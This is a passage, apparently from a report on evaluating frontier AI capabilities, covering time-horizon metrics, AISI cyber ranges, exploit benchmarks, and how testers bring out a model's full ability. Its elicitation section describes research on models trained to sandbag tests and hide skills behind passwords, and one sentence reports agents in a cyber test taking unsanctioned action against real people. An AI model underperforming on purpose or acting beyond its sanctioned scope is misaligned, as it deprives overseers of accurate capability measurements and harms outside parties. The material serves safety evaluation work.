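Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ (beta) is the steepness of the curve. If $h$ is 2 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. Its horizon at the stricter 80% level is therefore half an hour.

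The logarithm of $h$ serves as ability and the logarithm of $t$ as difficulty. Here, difficulty comes from how long people take rather than from the models' answers, so testers can place a new task on the scale without anchor items once they know how long people need for it. But they have to assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is only roughly true.

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. This doesn't mean that the model works for that long, or that it can do everything a person could do in that time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

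The tasks near a model's horizon influence the estimate most, and there may be few of them. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks of one to four hours. It was unclear exactly which tasks these were, but most of the candidates involved hacking competitions or machine-learning engineering. AI companies train their models in those skills because customers want them. A longer horizon may therefore partly reflect practice at a few kinds of work, even if nobody intended to improve the score.

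### Why the upper bound disappears

To find where the curve crosses 50%, testers need tasks that the model often fails. METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval that extended up to 60 hours. Its test had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of them.

METR calculates the interval by drawing new task lists at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. Some of these lists contain very few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so the curve falls very slowly and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. The lower end of the interval is more certain because many shorter tasks constrain it. If a model solved every task, the interval would have no upper bound.

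The estimate for Opus 4.6 is good evidence that the model could do long tasks but poor evidence that it couldn't do much longer ones. This is a serious weakness in a misuse test, because a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs an upper bound on what the model can do.

Even the central figure of 12 hours depends on choices that could reasonably have gone another way. METR tried several of them:

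- It changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell to 9 hours, although the altered results were better than the real ones, because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.
- It left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total. The horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
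- It estimated the effect of errors in the human times. Correcting for them might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not exclude anything from no reduction to 60%.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Time horizons for cyberattack

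METR's tests mainly cover software. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, an independent research note, Peters (2025) applied the method to five sets of hacking tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. Peters later described the study's weaknesses in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Each model had only one attempt at each task, many of the human completion times were AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from "capture the flag" contests, where players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text.

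The UK institute, AISI, has its own, larger series. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the 50% horizon at under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single earlier model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even this faster trend.

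The institute had also run short of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The institute could calculate a horizon only because it stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, success rates were too high to fit a curve.

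Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to measure how quickly AI's offensive cyber capabilities are growing. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

| Estimate | Success level | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
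|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | about 5 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | 50% | over an hour by mid-2025 | about 8 months |
| AISI, May 2026 | 80% | upper bound very uncertain | 4.7 months, before the two latest models |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder, 2026 | 50% | about 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

For mid-2025, the first two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten at the same success level. The teams used different tasks, different ways of estimating human times and different numbers of attempts, so their horizons can't be compared directly. The doubling times agree better, because a team that overestimates every task's length by the same factor will still get the right growth rate. Over two years, though, a doubling time of eight months means an eightfold increase, and one of 4.7 months means a 34-fold increase.

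All four estimates show rapid growth, but most of these tasks are self-contained puzzles, so the estimates don't show what models could do against a defended network.

### Comparing generations fairly

Changing a test can alter how the same models compare. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its test, removed 15 and revised 53. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the old and new results for the models that METR ran again. On the old version, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes and one version of GPT-4 had 8.5 minutes, a ratio of 16. On the new version, they had 214 and 3.6 minutes, a ratio of 59. Comparing GPT-5's new result with GPT-4's old one would give a ratio of 25, which matches neither version of the test.

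METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR reran older models and published both sets of results under version numbers, so readers can see that the change in tasks contributed to the drop. The analysis needs a version number too, because corrections to it can also change the results. In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, and some fell by as much as 20%.

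Testers should also keep the scaffold the same, meaning the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. METR changed its scaffold at the same time as its tasks, so it compared the old and new scaffolds separately. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old scaffold, while the other three models showed no significant difference. On the new tasks, the two scaffolds gave very similar time horizons.

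Some comparisons deliberately change the scaffold along with the model. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people given eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 found the harder hacking challenges very difficult. With AI agents, people without cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges. This comparison fairly describes how the danger has grown, but it doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of better software around them.

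The computing budget is harder to choose, because the same limit affects models differently. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. When the institute raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend for the past year's models became about 60% steeper. A low limit keeps old and new results comparable but hides some of the progress. It is sensible to run every model at the same set of limits, including the old one so that the series continues, and to publish all the results.

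Finally, readers need to know how uncertain the comparison is. On METR's new version, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The intervals overlap, so the two horizons might be equal. However, METR draws its random task lists separately for each model, which ignores that both models did largely the same tasks and that an unusually easy task list would have raised both results. Drawing the same list for both models each time would give an interval for the ratio of their horizons, which would usually be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

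### When an old model is no longer available

Once developers withdraw an old model, nobody outside the company can run it on a new test. METR reran only 14 of the 33 models in its original series. Some of the others were no longer public, some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend, and the oldest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

METR combined its old results for the earliest models with the new results for later ones to keep a trend going back to 2019. The combined doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results for the two versions of GPT-4 that METR reran fell by 35% and 57%. If the earliest models' results would have fallen as much, the combined trend understates the growth.

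A model that was given both tests can act as a bridge between them. Suppose model A was given only the old test, model C only the new one, and model B both. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B on the old test plus the gap between B and C on the new one. Each added gap increases the error. If each gap has an independent standard error of 0.3, the sum of two has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.42, and the sum of four has one of 0.6. Using several bridge models reduces this error and limits the effect of any one model that happens to be unusually good at one test.

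It is better to test a model on the new tasks before it is withdrawn. METR did this for o1-preview and one version of GPT-4, though only with METR's old scaffold. Saving the model's answer to every item also helps, because testers can then drop a faulty item or correct the analysis without rerunning the model. But saved answers can't show how the model would have done on tasks written later, so testers also need some reference models that no company can withdraw. Open-weight models are the obvious choice, even if they are some months behind the best models.

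## Simulated networks and tasks with no known solution

Most of the hacking tasks behind these scales are self-contained puzzles that end once a model finds a weakness in one program. Someone attacking a company has to move from machine to machine, use whatever access each one gives, and recover when something fails. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but failures of this kind would make those tests overstate what a model can do in a real attack.

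The UK's AISI at first adapted puzzles from public hacking contests. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. The institute therefore began to build its own cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that testers let a model attack to measure how far it gets.

### How a cyber range works

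Testers give the model a computer with access to the simulated network, some software tools, a goal and a limit on tokens. The model then works alone, using the result of each command to choose the next, until it reaches the goal or runs out of tokens. The goal is usually something that a program can check, such as retrieving a piece of data that exists only on a protected machine. Nobody has to judge whether the attack would have worked, which avoids the grading problems in the DNA design tests.

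If the designers planned a route through the network, they can divide it into steps and count how many the model completes. This lets them compare models that all fail to reach the end. But the steps are not equally hard, so a model that completes half of them may have done much less than half the work.

Testers also record the tokens, money and hours each run uses. They need to restore the network between runs, because changes left by one model would spoil the comparison if they helped the next. RAND saw one AI model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND's concern was about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired, but the same problem applies to tests.

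### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known early range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The planned route has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

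Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Multiplying the computing budget by a given factor added about the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off. The number of steps a model completes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its budget.

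In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, these success rates are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88% for six successes and 7% to 65% for three. Chance could explain much of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

AISI also has a seven-step range called Cooling Tower, where the target is an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so testers learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. An early failure in any long attack hides what the model could have done later, and testers can reduce this problem by starting some runs at a later step.

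The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI warned in April 2026 that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

### Zero Energy

The institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, is the simulated network that both Astra models broke into but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and is divided into corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security reports that its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on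 the machines.

Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

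The models started with network access but no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the research section, and they proved it by obtaining the network's stored, scrambled copy of its chief administrator's password. AISI gave them the objective but no hints. The results below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
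|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none | none |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. When designers plant a weakness in a range, a model may succeed by recognising a familiar pattern and applying a known method. Success on Zero Energy is better evidence of original work because its designers had no such method in mind.

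This approach makes failures harder to interpret. Designers who haven't planned a route can't list its steps in advance. They can still record which parts of the network a model has taken over, but they can't tell from a failure alone whether the model nearly succeeded or went wrong from the start. They also couldn't be sure beforehand that the range was solvable. It became clear that Sol had failed at a possible task only when the Astra models succeeded.

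Sol's failure is surprising because it had done so well on The Last Ones. If AISI had relied on the older range, it would have had little warning that Sol and the Astra models would perform so differently against a hardened network. Zero Energy was useful for that comparison even though it was solved on first use. But OpenAI released Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a range that takes five months to build has to be hard enough for models two releases ahead.

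### What 12 out of 12 supports

A perfect record does not mean that the model would always succeed. If its true success rate is $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is $p^{12}$. The lowest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

$$p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is therefore probably above 78%. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes gives a lower bound of 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Showing that a model succeeds more than 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row. At $168 per run, that would cost about $10,000, far less than five months of specialist work.

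The calculation works in reverse for a model that always fails, with a more troubling result. Twelve failures in twelve attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. At that rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer therefore needs many more failed runs to rule out a capability than successful runs to demonstrate one.

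More runs also can't show how a model would do on other networks. All 12 successes were on a single network with the same configuration and mistakes, so the 78% applies to Zero Energy and not to hardened networks in general. To estimate a general rate, testers would have to try the model on many different networks. Varying the layout and defences of an existing range would take less work than building each network from scratch, although the variants might share a weakness that their designers had missed.

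### The setup error and the missing defenders

Zero Energy did have such a weakness, which AISI's own review had missed. An error in a router's configuration let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting computer without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers as saying that the models in effect began from a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore about what a model can do once it has a foothold inside a company, and doesn't show whether it could have gained that foothold itself.

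AISI will strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It will then be able to see which part of the attack stops a model that fails. It will also need to rerun the Astra models on the corrected range to compare them with later models.

The lack of a security team matters more. Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects that defenders could detect attacks like these, though detection only helps if they react in time. The test provides no evidence about whether the models can hide from people looking for them.

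Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also only had to obtain one secret, not steal large amounts of data or shut the company down.

But some of the range's unrealistic features made it harder to attack. Real companies have employees whom an attacker can deceive and old machines that nobody maintains, and Zero Energy had neither. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh notes that the range may be more secure than many live networks. It also ran entirely on the company's own computers, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage their accounts. Cloud services could make an attack easier or harder, depending on how well the company has set them up.

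AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It is reasonable to treat the findings as a minimum for the models' ability on this network, but not for attacks on real companies, where a good security team might stop a model that always succeeds when nobody is monitoring the network.

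The institute also kept the range disconnected from the internet. That limits what a model can look up, but it is a sensible precaution after agents in an AISI cyber test earlier in 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

RAND recommends adding active defenders to cyber tests, and one such experiment suggests that they can make a large difference. Alias Robotics, a security company that develops its own AI models and has a commercial interest in AI defence, cites *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), in which AI attackers compromised every ordinary range but succeeded only 0% to 55% of the time once a defender was present. That success rates varied so widely fits the idea that the outcome depends heavily on the circumstances of the defence.

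Defenders also complicate comparisons between models. If testers improve the defender each year, newer attacking models could keep scoring 50% even as their ability rises sharply. Testers can keep one fixed version of the defender, or run an older attacking model against the new version. A human team of defenders would be more realistic, but it would be expensive and would learn from each run.

### Cost and time per success

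When two models always succeed, cost and time can still show which is better. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both reached the top of the scale, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a 61% lower median cost and a 64% lower median time.

For models that sometimes fail, the failed attempts have to count as well. If an attempt costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, someone who keeps trying until one works will pay, on average:

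$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its first 10 attempts at The Last Ones, using at most a billion tokens in total, or about 333 million per success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 73.1 million on a much harder network. The comparison is rough because different companies' models divide text into tokens differently. Counting only successful runs would understate the tokens needed per success for a model that rarely succeeds but is quick when it does. The tokens-per-success formula assumes that the attacker can keep trying, but on a monitored network a failed attempt may expose the attacker.

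The dollar figures are based on OpenAI's public prices, so a price cut would make an unchanged model look more efficient. Hours have a similar weakness because they depend partly on how quickly the company's servers respond. It makes sense to publish tokens, dollars and hours together.

Single runs are a poor basis for comparing models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost less than a third of its median cost, a larger gap than the one between the two Astra models' medians. With only one run each, the older model could easily have looked cheaper.

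Cost and time also affect how dangerous an attack is. Nearly any criminal can afford $429, so the lower price does not make a single attack affordable for many more people. It matters more to someone with a thousand targets, who would pay roughly $168,000 instead of $429,000. Shorter attacks leave defenders less time to respond. A security team that starts work in the morning has a good chance of interrupting a 42-hour attack, but a five-hour attack could begin and end overnight.

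This measure will eventually stop being useful too. If the cost of a success falls from $5 to $2, testers can still rank the models, but the difference will be trivial beside an attacker's other expenses. The time a success takes can't keep falling, because even a perfect attacker has to wait for the network's machines to respond. Now that AISI has published a technical report on Zero Energy, later models may have learned about the range in training. They could then solve it more cheaply without being any better at attacking unfamiliar networks.

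### Flaws that became public after training

A simulated network takes months to build, but testers can get test material much faster from newly discovered flaws in widely used programs. They can ask a model to build a working attack that exploits a flaw it could not have read about.

ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, is made from older flaws of this kind. The security company MindFort says it covers 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, across 13 Chrome releases. To pass, a model must make a real copy of the browser run code chosen by the attacker. OpenAI limited its replacement test to flaws from the summer of 2026 so that Astra could not recall a published explanation or attack.

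Choosing recent flaws does not fully prevent a model from relying on what it learned in training. Open-source projects sometimes publish a repair before they announce the flaw, so clues may appear before the official announcement. Developers may also add newer material late in training. A model can also adapt an attack it knows from a similar flaw, but real attackers do this too, so it is fair to count it as skill. Testers also have to block web searches during the test, or the model can look the flaw up.

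A flaw is a fresh test only for models whose training data ends before the flaw became public. Training data from the following winter may include descriptions of every flaw in OpenAI's test. Such a test is therefore good for comparing a new model with its predecessors, whose training data doesn't cover the flaws either, but poorly suited to comparing it with its successors.

Each new generation of models needs a new batch of flaws, and batches will vary in difficulty. With only 20 flaws in each, one batch may be much easier to exploit than the next, which is another reason to run an earlier model on both.

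### Flaws that nobody has found

Testers can avoid published answers altogether by asking a model to find flaws that are unknown to everyone. Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware and sets a concrete security goal for each challenge. It is the part of Irregular's testing with the most room left. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the firm's 22 short, single-skill challenges at least once, and its average success rate on the longer scenarios of CyScenarioBench rose to 59%, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The FrontierCyber results were lower:

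| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty grades do not match the models' results. Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Chance could explain some of this if each grade has few challenges. What makes a system hard for a human expert may also differ from what makes it hard for a model. For now, the comparison between the two models within a grade is more reliable than the grades themselves.

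The zeros in the last row are ambiguous. An elite challenge might be too hard for both models, or the system might contain no flaw that would achieve the goal. Because the challenge has no known solution, testers can't tell in advance whether success is possible. A success needs little interpretation, because the model has broken a real product that its makers were trying to protect. Such tests are therefore much better at showing that a dangerous capability exists than at ruling one out.

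### What testers owe the makers of the software

When a model finds a previously unknown flaw in real software, the tester has a working attack on a product that people are using. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before publishing the details. According to MindFort, OpenAI told the maintainers about two previously unknown flaws that Astra found and combined in pre-release testing.

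Disclosing a flaw eventually makes it public, so it can't be reused to test newer models. Keeping it secret for reuse would leave the product's users exposed, and other people with a similar model might find the same flaw. Testers can still keep a copy of the unrepaired software and use it to compare older models.

The duty to wait also makes the results harder to check. Outsiders cannot examine the attack until a fix is available, which may be after the company has released the model. Until then, the tester can ask the maintainers to confirm the flaw, or show the evidence to a trusted institute. Maintainers have limited time, and some are volunteers, so testers should reproduce each flaw before reporting it. If a model finds hundreds of flaws, reproducing them could take longer than the test.

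## Finding out the most a model can do

A test score records what a model did with the instructions, tools and budget a tester gave it. Someone planning harm may have more time, better software or a copy of the model they can modify. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what a determined user could get the model to do. Because of this gap, a capability score is normally a minimum estimate, as AISI's result on Zero Energy was.

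*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring those answers out. Testers can show that a model possesses a capability by finding one such prompt, but failing to find one, even after many attempts, does not prove that the model lacks the capability.

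The gap also depends on how the user accesses the model. Someone who uses a model through a company's servers can change the prompts and the software around it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it, so tests of such a model should account for retraining.

### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared different ways of improving a finished model by asking how much extra training computing would have had the same effect. If a model that took $C$ units of computing to train performs as well with a new technique as a model that took $C'$ units performs without it, then:

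$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
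| Training to use a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Agent software | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single one. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their products, so a user who adds them today probably gains much less. But the general finding still holds. Bengio and colleagues report that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

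### Prompts

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get more out of a model. Testers reword the instructions, add solved examples or give the model a role to play. This takes little computing power but a lot of staff time, because every combination of prompt, model and task needs repeated runs.

Prompting is an unreliable way to find out the most a model can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team secretly trained some models to underperform on tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team tried solved examples and 16 other prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Seemingly unrelated prompts also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform, and different models responded to different prompts. A prompt that worked well on one model may therefore do little for the next.

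### Scaffolds and tools

Testers can also give a model a web browser, specialist programs, or software that tracks its progress and assigns parts of the task to other copies of the model. This takes engineering time and usually uses more tokens.

Web browsing helps a model much more in some subjects than in others. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. In biology, most of the improvement came from adding a web browser and removing refusals. In hacking contests, the model did not use the browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

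Most of the hacking failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and had little to do with its hacking skill. A better scaffold might prevent some of these mistakes. OpenAI used only basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues cite other studies in which more elaborate scaffolds improved results. They did try having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, but this helped very little.

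### Attempts and computing budget

An attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a tester who gives it ten attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while someone who makes 367 attempts has a 97% chance. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Making that many attempts may be practical for someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program, but on a live network it would probably give the attacker away.

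More attempts help only if the user can recognise a success. An attack on software either works or doesn't, so failures are easy to discard. Bad laboratory advice may look like good advice until someone has spent weeks following it. A user who can't tell which answers are good could take the most common one, but Wallace and colleagues found that this did not improve scores on a multiple-choice biology test.

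A larger budget for each attempt can matter more, as AISI found when it raised its token limit. Testers with enough money can fairly easily measure this source of the gap between a model's test scores and the most it can do, by checking whether scores are still rising at their largest budget.

### Further training

Testers who can alter a model may train it to stop refusing, or to become better at a dangerous subject. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues did both with gpt-oss before its release in August 2025, and the company did not release the altered models. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

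The team compared its biology version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. The team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, so that its scores would reflect its ability. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by small margins. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

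Further training did much less for hacking. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already had extensive training in working as an agent.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

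The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the rival open-weight models did not get the same training and tools. But the team's training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, so an attacker with better data might have got further. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds, because many small steps could eventually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

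A developer can repeat the exercise on its next open-weight model, but the finding that training added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability may not hold for a model with stronger general skills.

### Recovering hidden skills

Testers usually don't know how much ability they have failed to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by training models to hide skills. The models performed well when a prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password.

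On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem could also restore hidden performance on others. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, trial-and-error training still often worked.

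The researchers recovered less of the skill with poor demonstrations, however many they used. They therefore warned that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. This is now a practical concern in virology, where the best models outscore the experts who would write the demonstrations.

The later experiment by Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, was harder because the testers did not know which models were underperforming on purpose. Two of the five models were doing so. The testers classified one of the five correctly using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two once they could also train the models.

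Training was much better at recovering hidden skills than at showing which models had hidden them. One correct demonstration restored full performance in both underperforming models, though the team established this for one of them only after the exercise. But honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 percentage points on science questions. One of the underperforming models gained about 35 points on a hacking test, although it had been hiding only 13.

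That is a problem for anyone trying to catch a deceptive model. It matters less in misuse testing, because a determined user could do the same training, whether it reveals a skill or teaches one. However, training on demonstrations from other tasks did not reliably recover a skill that a model hid on only one test, so testers may need new demonstrations for each new test.

Both studies relied on password locks, which may be unusually easy to undo. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model to withhold what it knew, and report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that it resisted elicitation better than password-locked models.

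### How refusals distort a score

Refusals can hide a great deal of a model's ability. In one test, OpenAI had gpt-oss write long answers to questions about biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused, but after further training it scored higher than the experts' mark of about 20%.

Testers who can't get a version of the model that doesn't refuse may at least be able to have the developer turn off the separate filters around it, though the model itself may still refuse. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that when the UK and US government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, they ran the American comparison models with these system-level safeguards off.

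The score depends on how testers count refusals. For example, a model might refuse 40 of 100 questions, though it would get 60 right if it answered them all.

| Scoring method | It refuses questions it finds hard | It refuses questions it finds easy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 48% | 24% |
| Refused questions are left out | 80% | 40% |
| Refusals count as right | 88% | 64% |

The model would have got 12 of the refused questions right in the middle column and 36 in the last column. Leaving those questions out therefore makes the score 20 points too high in the middle column and 20 points too low in the last. The score is accurate only if the refused questions are about as hard for the model as the rest. Models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and there is no reason to expect those to be of average difficulty.

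If the model performs as well as it can on the questions it answers, its true score lies between the results in the top and bottom rows, which differ by the share of questions the model refused. Publishing both figures is therefore better than publishing a single corrected score, and a wide range means that the test has measured very little.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the assessment, but the models kept their trained refusals. SecureBio gave the later version four sets of questions:

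| Question set | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | practical virology | 52.0% | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | essential laboratory methods | 56.2% | none |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | viruses of particular concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

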